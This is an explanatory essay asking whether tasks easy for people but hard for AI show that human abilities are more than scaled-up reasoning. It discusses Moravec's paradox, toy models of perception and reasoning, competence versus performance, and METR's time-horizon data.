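# Do tasks that are easy for people but hard for AI show that human abilities are more than scaled-up reasoning?

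## What is the claim, and what do "easy", "reasoning" and "scaling" mean in it?

In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's language model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers open since 1859. That January, *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan in AI as Normal Technology, gave playing soccer as an example of something easy for people but still hard for AI.

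Contrasts of this kind are called Moravec's paradox, after the roboticist Hans Moravec. Strictly, the paradox is the observation that machines reach adult level on reasoning tests more easily than they match an infant's perception and movement. Some writers infer from this that human abilities are not just reasoning in larger amounts, and that scaling up one kind of capability will therefore not produce general intelligence, meaning a system that can do the full range of things people can do. This inference is much stronger than the observation, which could be true of the machines of a particular decade without implying anything about people.

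### From Moravec to Rickard

Moravec (1988), in *Mind Children*, wrote that computers came to adult level at checkers or intelligence tests with comparative ease, but that it was "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in seeing and moving about. He attached a picture of the mind to the comparison. Deliberate reasoning, he believed, is "the thinnest veneer of human thought", and it works only because a much older and mostly unconscious knowledge of how to perceive and move supports it. Abstract thought is on this view a recent trick, which feels difficult because people have not yet mastered it. (Critics, Narayanan among them, dispute the evolutionary story behind this.)

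The inference about human abilities depends more on the remark that reasoning is a veneer than on the comparison with a one-year-old. The comparison describes what engineers could and could not build in 1988. The remark is about people, and if it is right, a system that had only reasoning would have only the surface of what a person has.

Moravec did not treat the gap as permanent. In his 1991 essay *The Universal Robot*, he rated the average computer a million times more powerful than a person at arithmetic and about equal to one in very narrow areas of rational thought, such as chess or theorem proving. He put perception, movement and common sense at the opposite extreme from arithmetic. In the preface to a later book, Moravec (1998) conceded that his near-term projections had failed in one big respect, because nobody yet had a mobile robot to help around the house. He still expected such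 robots and was pursuing a business plan to build them.

The best-known short version of the idea comes from the psychologist Steven Pinker. Looking back in *The Language Instinct* (1994) on three and a half decades of work on AI, he concluded that "the hard problems are easy and the easy problems are hard". His version covers hard and easy problems of every kind, without singling out perception and movement. The online essay *Moravec's Paradox Comes From The Availability Heuristic* therefore distinguishes Moravec's own claim from the popular one, which most people now have in mind.

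Matt Rickard, who writes a newsletter on startups, engineering and AI, took the generalisation further in a very short post, *Moravec's Paradox*, on 9 October 2023 (Rickard, 2023). He repeats the familiar contrast between chess programs, which are easy, and self-driving cars, which are hard. He then says that tasks people find easy may not carry over easily to AI, and adds in a parenthesis that he thinks this is true "even within reasoning tasks". He concludes that AI will not replace humans and "might complement us" instead. He argues for neither the parenthesis nor the conclusion. Moravec described a gap between reasoning and the skills of perception and movement, which a lack of eyes and hands could explain. That explanation would not cover the gap Rickard suspects within reasoning itself, where a system might complete a difficult proof and then miss a simple question stated in plain words.

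The date of Rickard's post matters too. The research group Epoch AI recalls in *FrontierMath* that high school mathematics was still a challenge for AI in mid-2024. So when Rickard wrote, the machines that reasoned well were specialised ones, like his chess programs, and his remark is better read as a conjecture about general models than as a report on them. Commenters on the post disputed his conclusion. One said that robots were about to match children's perception and mobility, and another pointed out that hard cases of this kind only set a higher bar for AI. Such cases are no reason to think that a machine that cleared the bar would complement people rather than replace them.

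### Three senses of "easy"

A task can be easy in the sense that it takes little conscious effort, as recognising a face does. This sense is closest to Moravec's talk of unconscious knowledge, and to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's 1986 remark that "we're least aware of what our minds do best".

A task can also seem easy because people hardly differ in how well they do it. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, argues that people judge a task's difficulty by how much better the best performers are than the median person, or than the person judging. One mathematician may be ten times as productive as another, whereas nearly everyone controls their muscles about equally well, so mathematics looks hard and muscle control looks easy. Erdil thinks muscle control is actually the harder of the two.

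Finally, "easy" may only mean that the task takes little time.

These senses usually go together, which is why writers switch between them, but a task can be easy in one sense and not in another. A chess master sees a good move in a second without strain, but most people would not find it in an hour. Almost anyone can write out the numbers from one to ten thousand, though it would take most of a working day. Counting the people in a crowded photograph takes attention and effort, yet most careful adults get close to the right number.

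From here on, a *human-easy task* is one that nearly all ordinary adults do correctly, quickly and without special training. This definition adds a time limit to the sense of "easy" as little variation between people. It leaves out conscious effort because researchers can measure accuracy and speed by testing a few hundred people, but can learn about effort only by asking them. "Special" training means training that most adults lack, so reading a street sign is human-easy in a country with universal schooling. Kicking a ball around with friends is also human-easy, but playing in a professional league is not.

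The definition also doesn't refer to machines, so whether tasks that are easy for people are hard for AI is an empirical question, and the answer can change. Erdil compares multiplying ten-digit numbers in one's head, which people find very hard, with drawing a box around each cat in a photograph, which they find trivial. Computers could do the multiplication in the 1950s but didn't match people at drawing the boxes until the 2010s.

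### What counts as reasoning

*Reasoning* here means reaching an answer through explicit intermediate steps, as in a proof, a plan or a model's written chain of thought. The definition is deliberately narrow because if reasoning included everything a brain does with information, even recognising a face would count, and the claim that human abilities are more than reasoning would be false by definition.

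Machine reasoning has also changed since 1988. As Narayanan points out, the programs Moravec admired were systems like STRIPS, a 1970s planner that used explicit rules to work out how to stack blocks. Such programs did well in closed domains with complete rules, such as chess, but quickly broke down elsewhere. Current language models learn from data to write out their intermediate steps, mostly in ordinary language. What was true of STRIPS may well not be true of a model like Claude, so claims about Claude's strengths and failures need their own evidence.

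### How developers make a model, and what they can scale

Developers start with a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. In the first stage, *pretraining*, the network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). The training procedure then shifts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next, and repeats this over an enormous body of text. Because pretraining rewards predicting what people wrote, it rewards truth only to the extent that people wrote true things. A *multimodal model* also takes images or video. Usually, software cuts each picture into small patches, converts each patch into a list of numbers, and feeds these lists to the network along with the text.

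A later stage, *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), rewards correct answers directly. The model gets a problem whose answer a program can check, such as an equation to solve or a piece of code that must pass certain tests. It writes a number of attempts, each with its intermediate steps. Suppose that it makes eight attempts and that three end in the right answer. Training then makes the choices in those three attempts more probable and the choices in the other five less so. Nobody has to show the model a good line of reasoning, since whatever steps tend to end in correct answers become more common. (Developers also train models on human ratings of their answers, largely to make them helpful and well behaved.)

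However, RLVR needs a checker. Narayanan suggests that the lack of one may be what limits AI in fields like law, where a model cannot write millions of arguments and get immediate feedback on which were good. Mathematics and programming have plenty of checkable problems, so a model's training can be very uneven across fields, regardless of how intrinsically hard each one is.

*Scaling* means improving a system by adding computing power, data or model size while keeping the method much the same. Developers can scale pretraining, with a larger network and more text and images. They can scale reinforcement learning, with more problems and more attempts at each. They can also scale thinking time, without further training, by letting the model write more before it answers. Epoch AI's tests on unsolved problems allow a model up to a million tokens of output per attempt and four attempts per problem,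 according to its *About FrontierMath*. OpenAI also used long runs for a large batch of mathematical results it released in October 2026. Most of them took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking compute on average, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

Erdil attributes differences in performance between systems to compute, data and algorithms, and only compute and data fall under scaling. In practice companies change all three at once, which makes it difficult to tell how much of an improvement comes from scaling.

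This affects what "scaling one kind of capability" can mean, because developers can't add a capability directly. They add inputs and see which capabilities grow. The closest they can come to adding more reasoning is to scale RLVR on mathematics and code, or thinking time. Pretraining on more images and video is also scaling, but it gives the model more data about how things look. If a model still counts objects badly after a lot of RLVR, that is some evidence against the idea that more reasoning will fix its vision, but much weaker evidence against scaling in general.

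### How well models reason in late 2026

The inference works only if AI reasoning is strong. If it were weak, failures on tasks that are easy for people would show only that the models were poor in general. That was a reasonable suspicion in 2023, but by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, AI systems were solving problems designed to be within reach of only top human experts. In August 2026, according to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, an internal version of the company's next model produced new results on ten long-standing open problems, using about $2,000 worth of tokens. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) records that on 8 September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow and one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. OpenAI had released the finished model by the autumn. Its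 *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports that the model scored 98% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems, compared with 83% for its predecessor. The announcement also describes a proof that infinitely many pairs of primes lie within 186 of each other, which improves on the previous best bound of 240. In October, an unreleased OpenAI model produced 722 manuscripts, with results in 372 families, after attempting roughly 4,000 problems. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed on 20 November.

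Alpöge published that proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which software can check every step of a mathematical argument. A day later, after several independent checking programs had accepted the proof, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the statement and proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). As recently as August, Claude had tried to prove the hypothesis and failed, obtaining instead a smaller result on the Riemann zeta function, which the hypothesis is about, as Anthropic reported at the time.

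The reasoning on the Riemann hypothesis was only partly the model's own. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a comparison between Alpöge's months of repeated, expert-guided work with Claude and the October results, most of which came from a single prompt. The October results are therefore clearer evidence of what a model can do by itself, though each is less famous. They cover fewer than one in ten of the problems OpenAI tried, but mathematicians had not solved these problems either.

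Narayanan wrote in January that AI reasoning able to replace human expertise in open-ended fields, such as law or scientific research, was "still very much unsolved". Results from the rest of the year contradicted this for research mathematics. His distinction between closed and open domains still holds, because proofs are among the easiest things to check and scores outside mathematics are more mixed. GPT-6 Astra answered 96% of the questions in GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, but only 57% in Humanity's Last Exam, a broad collection of questions by specialists, even with tools. These figures come from OpenAI, which reports the best score at any setting of thinking time. The evidence supports expert-level reasoning in mathematics, given enough time to think, and that is enough to make it puzzling when models fail at tasks people find easy.

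## What would have to be true for the conclusion to follow?

A model that proves new theorems and then miscounts the chairs in a photograph is puzzling, but a puzzle is not an argument. Rickard stated his conclusion without giving any steps towards it, so anyone who wants to defend it has to supply them. Let S be an AI system and T a human-easy task. The argument then runs:

1. S fails at T.
2. S reasons at least as well as people do.
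3. If human skill at T were only more reasoning, S would succeed at T.
4. So human skill at T is not only more reasoning.

The argument is valid because its conclusion follows from steps 1 and 3 alone. Step 2 matters only as the reason for believing step 3, since a system that reasoned badly might fail at T even if T required only reasoning.

The conclusion follows only if "reasoning" means the same thing throughout the argument. S earned its reputation in mathematics, but T may require a different kind of reasoning. ARC, for example, is a set of puzzles in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid of each pair into the other, and applies it to a new grid. ARC's makers present it as a test of abstraction and reasoning in general, but *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) argues that it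 draws only on visuospatial reasoning, which means spotting analogies between things one sees. A system could be excellent at proofs and poor at visuospatial reasoning, and then step 2 would be false for the kind of reasoning T requires.

If "reasoning" covers every kind of reasoning, system S's failure at task T is itself evidence that S reasons less well than people, so nobody could establish steps 1 and 2 together. Defining reasoning narrowly, as working through explicit intermediate steps, avoids this problem but makes the conclusion almost obvious for many tasks. People don't recognise their mothers by working through a chain of propositions, and psychologists knew that without studying AI failures. A failing system might add evidence that explicit reasoning cannot replace whatever people use, but that is a claim about machines, not about human abilities.

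### Four conclusions

People who cite the gap tend to run together four different conclusions:

- Human skill at T is not an exercise of general reasoning.
- Human abilities have several independent sources.
- Scaling reasoning alone will not get AI systems to succeed at T.
- No scaling of any kind will.

The numbered steps lead only to the claim about human skill at T. Even if they are sound, and counting chairs takes eyesight as well as reasoning, it doesn't follow that the two have independent sources. Both might develop through one learning process, or people who are good at one might tend to be good at the other. Test scores from people can help settle whether a general factor of this kind exists, but an AI system's failures cannot.

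The argument gives some support to the claim about scaling reasoning. If S already reasons better than people and still fails at T, then an amount of reasoning that would be enough for a person is not enough for S. But the argument describes S only at a single time, and S might succeed with more reasoning. To predict whether it would, we need a further premise about how performance at T changes as reasoning improves.

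The forecast also doesn't depend on the claim about people. The computer scientist Richard Sutton (2019) recalls in *The Bitter Lesson* that the program that beat the world chess champion in 1997 relied on massive, deep search. Researchers who had tried to build in human understanding of chess objected that people did not play that way. They were right about people, but the program still won. A machine may therefore match a human skill by calculation even if people don't use reasoning to do it.

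The steps give no evidence for or against the claim that no scaling will work, because they cover only reasoning. Developers can also scale up training on images and video, or a robot's practice with its hands.

### Two toy models

Whether better reasoning improves performance on T depends on how reasoning combines with whatever else T requires. Two very simple models show how much difference this makes.

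Suppose that T has two stages. S must take in the scene correctly and then reason correctly about it, and an error at either stage spoils the answer. If each stage has its own probability of going right, then

success = perception × reasoning.

With perception at 0.3, raising reasoning from 0.5 to 0.99 increases the success rate only from 15% to 30%, and better reasoning can't increase it further. A person with perception at 0.99 and reasoning at 0.8 succeeds 79% of the time, so S can reason better than people and still succeed far less often.

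Now suppose instead that S has a single ability, θ, which it brings to every task, and that each task has a difficulty b. Then

success = 1/(1 + exp(−(θ − b))).

When θ equals b, S succeeds half the time, and each further point of θ multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7. With b = 5, raising θ from 3 to 7 raises the probability of success from 0.12 to 0.88. This is the Rasch model, which *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) describes as the simplest model in item response theory, a branch of statistics that grew out of testing people. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses a closely related model to give each AI system a single capability number, but concedes that capability does not really reduce to one number.

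A single ability can explain why S proves theorems but miscounts chairs, provided that b measures difficulty for AI and not for people. Erdil notes that the two are at best weakly correlated. Suppose that for AI systems a certain proof has difficulty 2 and counting the chairs has difficulty 5. At θ = 3, S finds the proof 73% of the time and gets the count right 12% of the time. At θ = 7, the figures are 99% and 88%, so with more of the same ability S usually succeeds at both.

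So both models predict failure today, but they differ on whether T improves when reasoning improves. The question is whether the task's demands are what *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) calls compensatory, meaning that high capability in one respect can make up for low capability in another. In the product model, good reasoning cannot make up for poor perception.

Testing this requires an experiment that changes one ingredient while holding the other fixed. Comparing versions of a model usually doesn't do this, because companies change several things at once. If proofs and chair-counting improve together, both toy models can explain it. Some values also make the two models give similar results. With perception at 0.9, success in the product model rises from 0.45 to 0.89, much as it would with a single ability. And in the single-ability model, if b is 12 rather than 5, moving θ from 3 to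 7 leaves success below 1%, which looks like a permanent barrier even though a high enough θ would overcome it.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, did this for perception. They had one model describe each image of a puzzle in words, separately from the other images so that the descriptions could not give away the pattern, and then had a model reason from the descriptions. In one set of puzzles, ACRE, the solver must work out which objects make a board light up. When LLaVA-1.5, a weak older model, did both jobs, it succeeded 34.5% of the time. When the stronger GPT-4o wrote the descriptions and LLaVA-1.5 still did the reasoning, success rose to 82.5%. On the product model, LLaVA-1.5's reasoning must then have been at least 0.825, which puts its perception at no more than about 0.42. Even a perfect reasoner working from its descriptions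 would have failed more than half the time. (Each question has only three possible answers, so lucky guesses may blur these figures.)

The opposite change, adding reasoning while keeping perception the same, is closer to the test the argument requires. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's o3 model 480 grid puzzles from the ConceptARC collection, both as images and as text, with numbers standing for colours. When they raised the model's thinking time from the low to the medium setting, its score rose from 68.3% to 77.1% on the text version but fell from 6.7% to 5.6% on the images.

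If the text score is used as a proxy for reasoning, the product model predicts a gain of less than one percentage point on the images, too small to notice. If a single ability had improved by enough to explain the gain on text, the image score should have risen to about 10%. The result favours the product model, but not decisively, because it comes from one attempt per puzzle.

However, when Beger and colleagues let o3 write and run Python code, the same increase in thinking time raised its score on images from 18.1% to 29.2%. The model seems to have spent the extra time running more code, often with image-processing libraries, to identify what was in the picture. Here reasoning improved perception, but the product model treats the two as separate. How far reasoning can compensate for poor vision may depend on the tools provided by the harness, the software around the model. The models in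 both experiments also date from 2023 to 2025, and longer thinking is only one way to add reasoning. Training by RLVR might change how a model handles images in ways that longer thinking does not.

### Failing a test without lacking the ability

Step 1 is open to challenge too. Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, the underlying knowledge or capacity, from performance, which is what someone does on a given occasion. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, gives the example of infants, who drop their favourite toys as if they knew nothing of gravity. But in experiments they stare longer at an object floating without support than at one resting on a surface, as though surprised. They know something about falling objects but have poor control of their hands.

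The distinction can also confirm that a difference is real. Chimpanzees raised among people don't learn to speak, possibly because of their vocal tract. So researchers raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, with human children and taught him sign language. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar.

Firestone asks for the same care with machines. Image classifiers seemed to fail bizarrely when they confidently labelled certain patterns of visual noise as a crossword puzzle, but they had to choose from a fixed list of labels. When Zhou and Firestone made people choose from such labels, people agreed with the machine more often than chance would predict. Other failures are harder to explain this way. Kim and colleagues trained nine networks to judge whether two shapes were the same or different, and all of them stayed at or near chance, although they had the same two answers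 to choose from as people do.

The philosophers Millière and Rathkopf (2024) argue in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* that researchers apply the distinction unevenly, readily doubting that a language model's success shows competence but accepting its failures as evidence that it lacks competence. One study found that people did better than language models on sentences with clauses nested inside one another, but the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received none. When Lampinen gave the models a few examples first, they did as well as people or better.

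Too little thinking time can also hide competence. Millière and Rathkopf describe a model that has to fill in what was too big in a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars to make lamps and needed larger jars. After a few steps of internal computation, the model ranks "jars" above "glow sticks". It correctly reverses that ranking when given more steps, with no further training.

How much this damages the argument depends on what fixes the failure. Suppose S miscounts the chairs in a photograph but counts them correctly from a written description. Then its reasoning was good enough, but its vision was not. People also have to see the chairs to count them, so the modest conclusion that the human skill includes seeing still holds. Seeing is part of this task, so poor vision is not an incidental obstacle, as clumsy hands are in a test of what infants know about gravity. But if clearer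 instructions or more memory are enough for S to count correctly, we learn nothing from the failure about how people count. A defender of the argument therefore has to try such fixes before relying on step 1.

How well people do these tasks also needs checking. Buckner uses the term "anthropofabulation" for judging machines against an inflated picture of human competence, and *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* finds this bias in criticisms of neural networks. ConceptARC's creators meant its puzzles to be easy for people, but people solved only 73% of them, so the set as a whole is not strictly easy for people. Wang and colleagues point out that ARC puzzles become far harder for people when the grids appear as lists of numbers, which is how language models usually receive them.

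### Different routes to the same skill

A model may match people's scores without having the same skill. On the text version of ConceptARC, o3 scored slightly higher than people did on the images. But when Beger and colleagues asked for the rule behind each answer, about 27% of o3's correct answers (in a run where it could use Python) came with a rule that was wrong or that worked for reasons the puzzle's makers hadn't intended. The figure for people was about 7%, although the researchers could not classify roughly a fifth of the human rules. In one puzzle, a person wrote that the solver should remove the top and bottom objects. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed sorting the shapes by size, then by the number that happened to stand for their colour, and removing the first two.

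That rule fit the examples but gave the wrong answer on the new grid. Still, an unfamiliar method isn't necessarily a poor one. Millière and Rathkopf imagine a language model that has learned a fully general but non-human way of adding numbers. They would call it mechanistic chauvinism to deny that this model can add. In their view, a method should be judged by whether it carries over to new cases.

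This weakens both the numbered argument and a possible reply to it. If S proves theorems by a different route from mathematicians, its success does not show that it has what people call reasoning, and its failure at T is weaker evidence about what that reasoning can do. If S one day counts chairs by writing out long calculations over pixels, that will not show that people count them that way. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) gives the general reason, which is that many systems with very different internal organisation can produce the same behaviour, so claims about people need evidence about people. The two claims about scaling do not have this problem, since they concern only whether machines will succeed and not how.

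### "Reward is enough" and "The Bitter Lesson"

In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) propose that all the abilities associated with intelligence serve a single goal, which is to maximise an agent's reward in its environment. Their example is a squirrel that, to avoid hunger, has to recognise good nuts, handle them, decide where to hide them, remember the places, and bluff other squirrels about where they are. In their view, nobody needs to specify these abilities one by one, because maximising reward in a complex enough environment requires them all.

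They point to AlphaZero, a program that learned to play the board game Go from a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Earlier researchers had worked on openings, tactics and endgames as separate problems and struggled to combine them. AlphaZero learned all of them together.

If this is right, it is a serious objection to the claim that human abilities have several independent sources, because a single process would also produce an impressive variety of skills. The evidence for it is thin. Go is a far simpler environment than a forest, and Silver and colleagues offer no guarantee about how much experience an agent would need. A critic writing in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) called the thesis "so vague as to be almost meaningless". Still, the hypothesis only has to be a real possibility to block the inference from many skills to many sources.

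A single reward could produce perception and reasoning as separate skills, so it does not follow that there is one *ability*. The product model would then describe the result well. Silver and colleagues give reasoning no special role. They give perception, language and social intelligence a section each, but include reasoning in a list of further abilities for the reader to consider. They also doubt that predicting text is enough even for the full richness of language, which people use alongside sight, gesture and action.

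Sutton's essay instead argues against researchers' habit of trying to build their own understanding of a problem into their systems. He says this helps for a while but then holds them back, and that general methods that exploit growing computing power work better in the end. His examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. The last two are easy for people and were once hard for AI, so they count directly against the view that no scaling will work.

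Sutton says that search and learning are the methods that can scale without limit. Speech recognition improved because systems learned from very large amounts of speech, not because they reasoned for longer about it. He thinks that the contents of minds are "irredeemably complex" and that designers should build in only methods for discovering that complexity. His argument doesn't settle how many separate things a system will have to learn.

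Someone who wanted to claim that reasoning alone suffices could appeal to an idea in Silver and Sutton's *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). A language model that can keep adding to its own text can in principle carry out any algorithm, including, given enough time, whatever computation a visual system performs. Silver and Sutton accept the principle but say that it concerns only the model's internal computation and does not connect the model to the world. A model can't deduce from axioms how wet cloth folds, so it has to learn that from data or by trying it out.

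Sutton made the same distinction in September 2025, in the interview *Richard Sutton* with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that mathematics and modelling the physical world are "very different things", and that "the empirical world has to be learned". He also called language "a small veneer on the surface", which is close to Moravec's phrase for deliberate reasoning. Others cite Sutton's essay in favour of scaling up language models, but he rejects the idea that reasoning alone will be enough. He wants to scale learning from experience, in which a system acts, sees what happens and adjusts, and he expects systems that learn this way to overtake those that depend on human text.

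## Is it true as a rule that what people find easy is hard for AI, and why would it be?

Pinker's version of the paradox is about problems in general, so a few striking examples cannot establish it. Narayanan argues in his essay for AI as Normal Technology that nobody has ever tested it, although many AI researchers, including pioneers he respects, repeat it as fact. To test it, one could measure how hard each task in a sample is for people and for AI, then plot one against the other. If the rule holds, the points should slope downwards.

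### The tasks nobody talks about

The rule is hard to test because the result depends on which tasks are sampled. Narayanan sorts tasks into four groups. Tasks that are easy for people but hard for AI, such as playing soccer, interest researchers because people show that the skill is possible. Tasks that are hard for people but easy for AI, such as searching the web, attract money because automating them makes people more productive. The other two groups get little attention. Judging how bright an image is, or playing tic-tac-toe, is easy for both, and programmers routinely solve thousands of such problems. Predicting stock prices or deciphering a lost script is hard for both, so there is little progress to report.

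Suppose that there are 100 tasks, with 25 in each group, and that people discuss only 5 from each of the two dull groups.

| | Easy for AI | Hard for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Easy for people | 25 tasks, 5 discussed | 25 tasks, all discussed |
| Hard for people | 25 tasks, all discussed | 25 tasks, 5 discussed |

Across all 100 tasks, the correlation between difficulty for people and difficulty for AI is exactly 0, because knowing that a task is easy for people tells us nothing about whether AI can do it. Across the 60 tasks that people discuss, the correlation is

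(5 × 5 − 25 × 25) / (30 × 30) = −0.67.

That is a strong negative relationship, and it comes entirely from the choice of tasks. Selecting tasks this way can even reverse a relationship. Suppose 40 tasks were easy for both people and AI, 40 were hard for both, 10 were easy only for people and 10 were easy only for AI. The true correlation would be +0.6. If people discussed all of the last 20 tasks but only one in five of the first 80, the correlation among the discussed tasks would be −0.11.

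The examples people cite also change over time. Computer vision used to be a standard illustration of the paradox, but Narayanan notes that people stopped citing it after AI's performance at recognising objects improved sharply around 2012. If people stop citing a task once machines can do it, the remaining examples will always seem to confirm the rule.

This is a good reason to distrust the usual evidence, but it doesn't show that the rule is false. The numbers above are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. It isn't even clear what counts as one task, since tic-tac-toe could be a single task or every position on the board could be its own. So "most tasks that are easy for people are hard for AI" has no definite truth value until someone says how to sample tasks. Narayanan calls the aphorism "neither true nor useful" in his subtitle, which is a stronger claim than his argument supports.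 We can still look at particular collections of tasks for which researchers have measured difficulty for both people and AI.

### How long people take and how often models succeed

The most detailed data come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that take a professional between about a second and 30 hours. A short task is to pick out which of four files is a shell script, and a long one is to speed up a program for testing financial trades. Skilled professionals made more than 800 timed attempts, and the researchers used the average time of the successful ones as each task's human time, except for 21 tasks whose time they had to estimate. Each AI model attempted each task about eight times.

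The models did much worse on the tasks that took people longer, whereas they should have done better if what is hard for people were easy for AI. Human time, measured on a logarithmic scale, accounted for about 80% of the variation in the models' average success rate (a correlation of about −0.9). This regularity lets METR give each model a *time horizon*, the length of task, in human time, that it completes half the time. GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, and o3, from 2025, had one of about 110 minutes.

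One likely reason for the pattern is that longer tasks have more steps, and so more chances to go wrong. A person or an AI that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete a ten-step task 90% of the time and a hundred-step task only 37% of the time.

But the strong correlation partly reflects the very wide range of task lengths. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's enlarged set of 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, using a version of the Rasch model that did not assume a straight-line relationship between human time and AI difficulty. The resulting curve rises steadily over most of the range but is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. On average, a task that takes a professional half an hour is therefore hardly more difficult for AI than one that takes three minutes, whereas one that takes five hours is much more difficult.

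Tasks that take people about the same time can also differ greatly in how hard they are for AI. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third and always failed at another third. Averages would hide these differences, which are the kind of surprise the paradox is about.

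The human times are uncertain as well. On a small set of real problems from METR's own code, Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. The longest tasks often have no measured human time. In its enlarged collection, METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that accounting for failed human attempts would raise the models' horizons by 28–47%. These errors affect the exact horizons, but they are small compared with the range of task times, from a second to 30 hours, so they can't plausibly reverse a strong relationship.

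A more serious limitation is that almost none of these tasks are easy for most people. A professional can recognise a shell script in three seconds, but most adults don't know what a shell script is. METR's data show that tasks that take experts longer are usually harder for AI, but they show very little about everyday tasks involving chairs or shirts.

### Other kinds of work

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) covered a much wider range of work, using 6,648 tasks from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations and answers from 41 language models. People with experience of the job estimated how long each task would take and rated the answers from 1 to 9, with 7 or more meaning that a manager could accept the answer without edits.

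Models again did only slightly worse on longer tasks. They succeeded 60% of the time overall, and making a task ten times as long lowers that rate to about 53%. The slope that Mertens and colleagues obtained from METR's data would lower it to about 34%. They considered whether workers' poor guesses about how long tasks take could explain the difference, but the typical guess would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5. They think it more likely that the tasks themselves differ, since METR's have definite right answers and theirs are usually open-ended.

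They also estimated the relationship separately for 22 families of jobs. In 11 of them, models did clearly worse on tasks that take people longer. In the other 11, including legal work and most health care, length made no detectable difference. Models did not do clearly better on longer tasks in any family, which is what the rule would require them to do.

Mertens and colleagues also filtered their sample. They used GPT-4 to discard any task on which it estimated that a language model would reduce the time needed by less than 10%, and they left out purely physical work. This removed many of the tasks in the soccer group before the comparison began. Their result suggests that the rule is false for work done in text, but it isn't evidence about everything people do.

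### Where the paradox survives

METR's data show something like the paradox only when one compares different fields. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the same method to nine existing benchmarks. Models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes in programming, competition mathematics and science questions. On tasks that require operating a computer through its screen, such as clicking through menus, their horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter.

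Suppose a model has a horizon of 100 minutes for programming and 2 minutes for using a screen, and its success rate falls with task length at the rate METR assumed. It will then complete 88% of ten-minute programming tasks but only 20% of ten-minute screen tasks. In each field, longer tasks are harder for the model, just as they are for people. But if a collection combines hour-long programming tasks with five-minute screen tasks, the model will complete 61% of the programming tasks and 31% of the screen tasks, so it does better on the tasks that take people longer.

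Both patterns can therefore be true. Within a field, tasks that are harder for people tend to be harder for AI too, but AI starts from a very different level in each field. Examples of the paradox usually compare a hard task from one field with an easy task from another, such as proving a theorem and folding a shirt, so they reflect the differences in level between fields. Moravec did this when he compared reasoning with the skills of a one-year-old. The data give much less support to Pinker's and Rickard's versions, which don't mention perception or movement.

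The steps in a task help explain the difference in level. The people who built OSWorld, one of the two screen benchmarks, found that 75% of the failures they examined came from inaccurate mouse clicks. If a model hits the right spot on only 80% of its clicks, it will complete a ten-click task about 11% of the time, although no single step requires any thought. A person makes the same clicks without noticing. (METR points out that this can't be the whole explanation, because models also did badly on WebArena, where they received the structure of the web page in text form.)

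Other fields don't fit the method at all. In video benchmarks, the length of a clip hardly predicts whether a model will answer a question about it correctly. Gemini 1.5 Pro got 82% right on clips shorter than two minutes and 67% on clips of half an hour to an hour. A question about a long film may need no more steps than one about a short film. But these results are weak evidence about what people find hard, since people can skip ahead in a video and METR had no measurements of how long people took.

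This work barely covers physical tasks. In a later note on the method's limits, METR (2026) put Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee at about two minutes. It put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, a stronger model, at 4 hours and 49 minutes on software tasks. METR also warned of a selection effect in its own tasks, most of which models cannot yet do but may manage within a year or two.

### Effort on the same problems

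Difficulty can be measured by how often someone fails or by how much work it takes to succeed. Andrea de Varda, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues at MIT compared people and reasoning models on the second measure in a 2025 study, described in MIT News' *The cost of thinking*. They gave both the same seven types of problems, timed the people to the millisecond, and counted the tokens in each model's chain of thought. Unlike a model's speed, its token count doesn't depend on the hardware it runs on.

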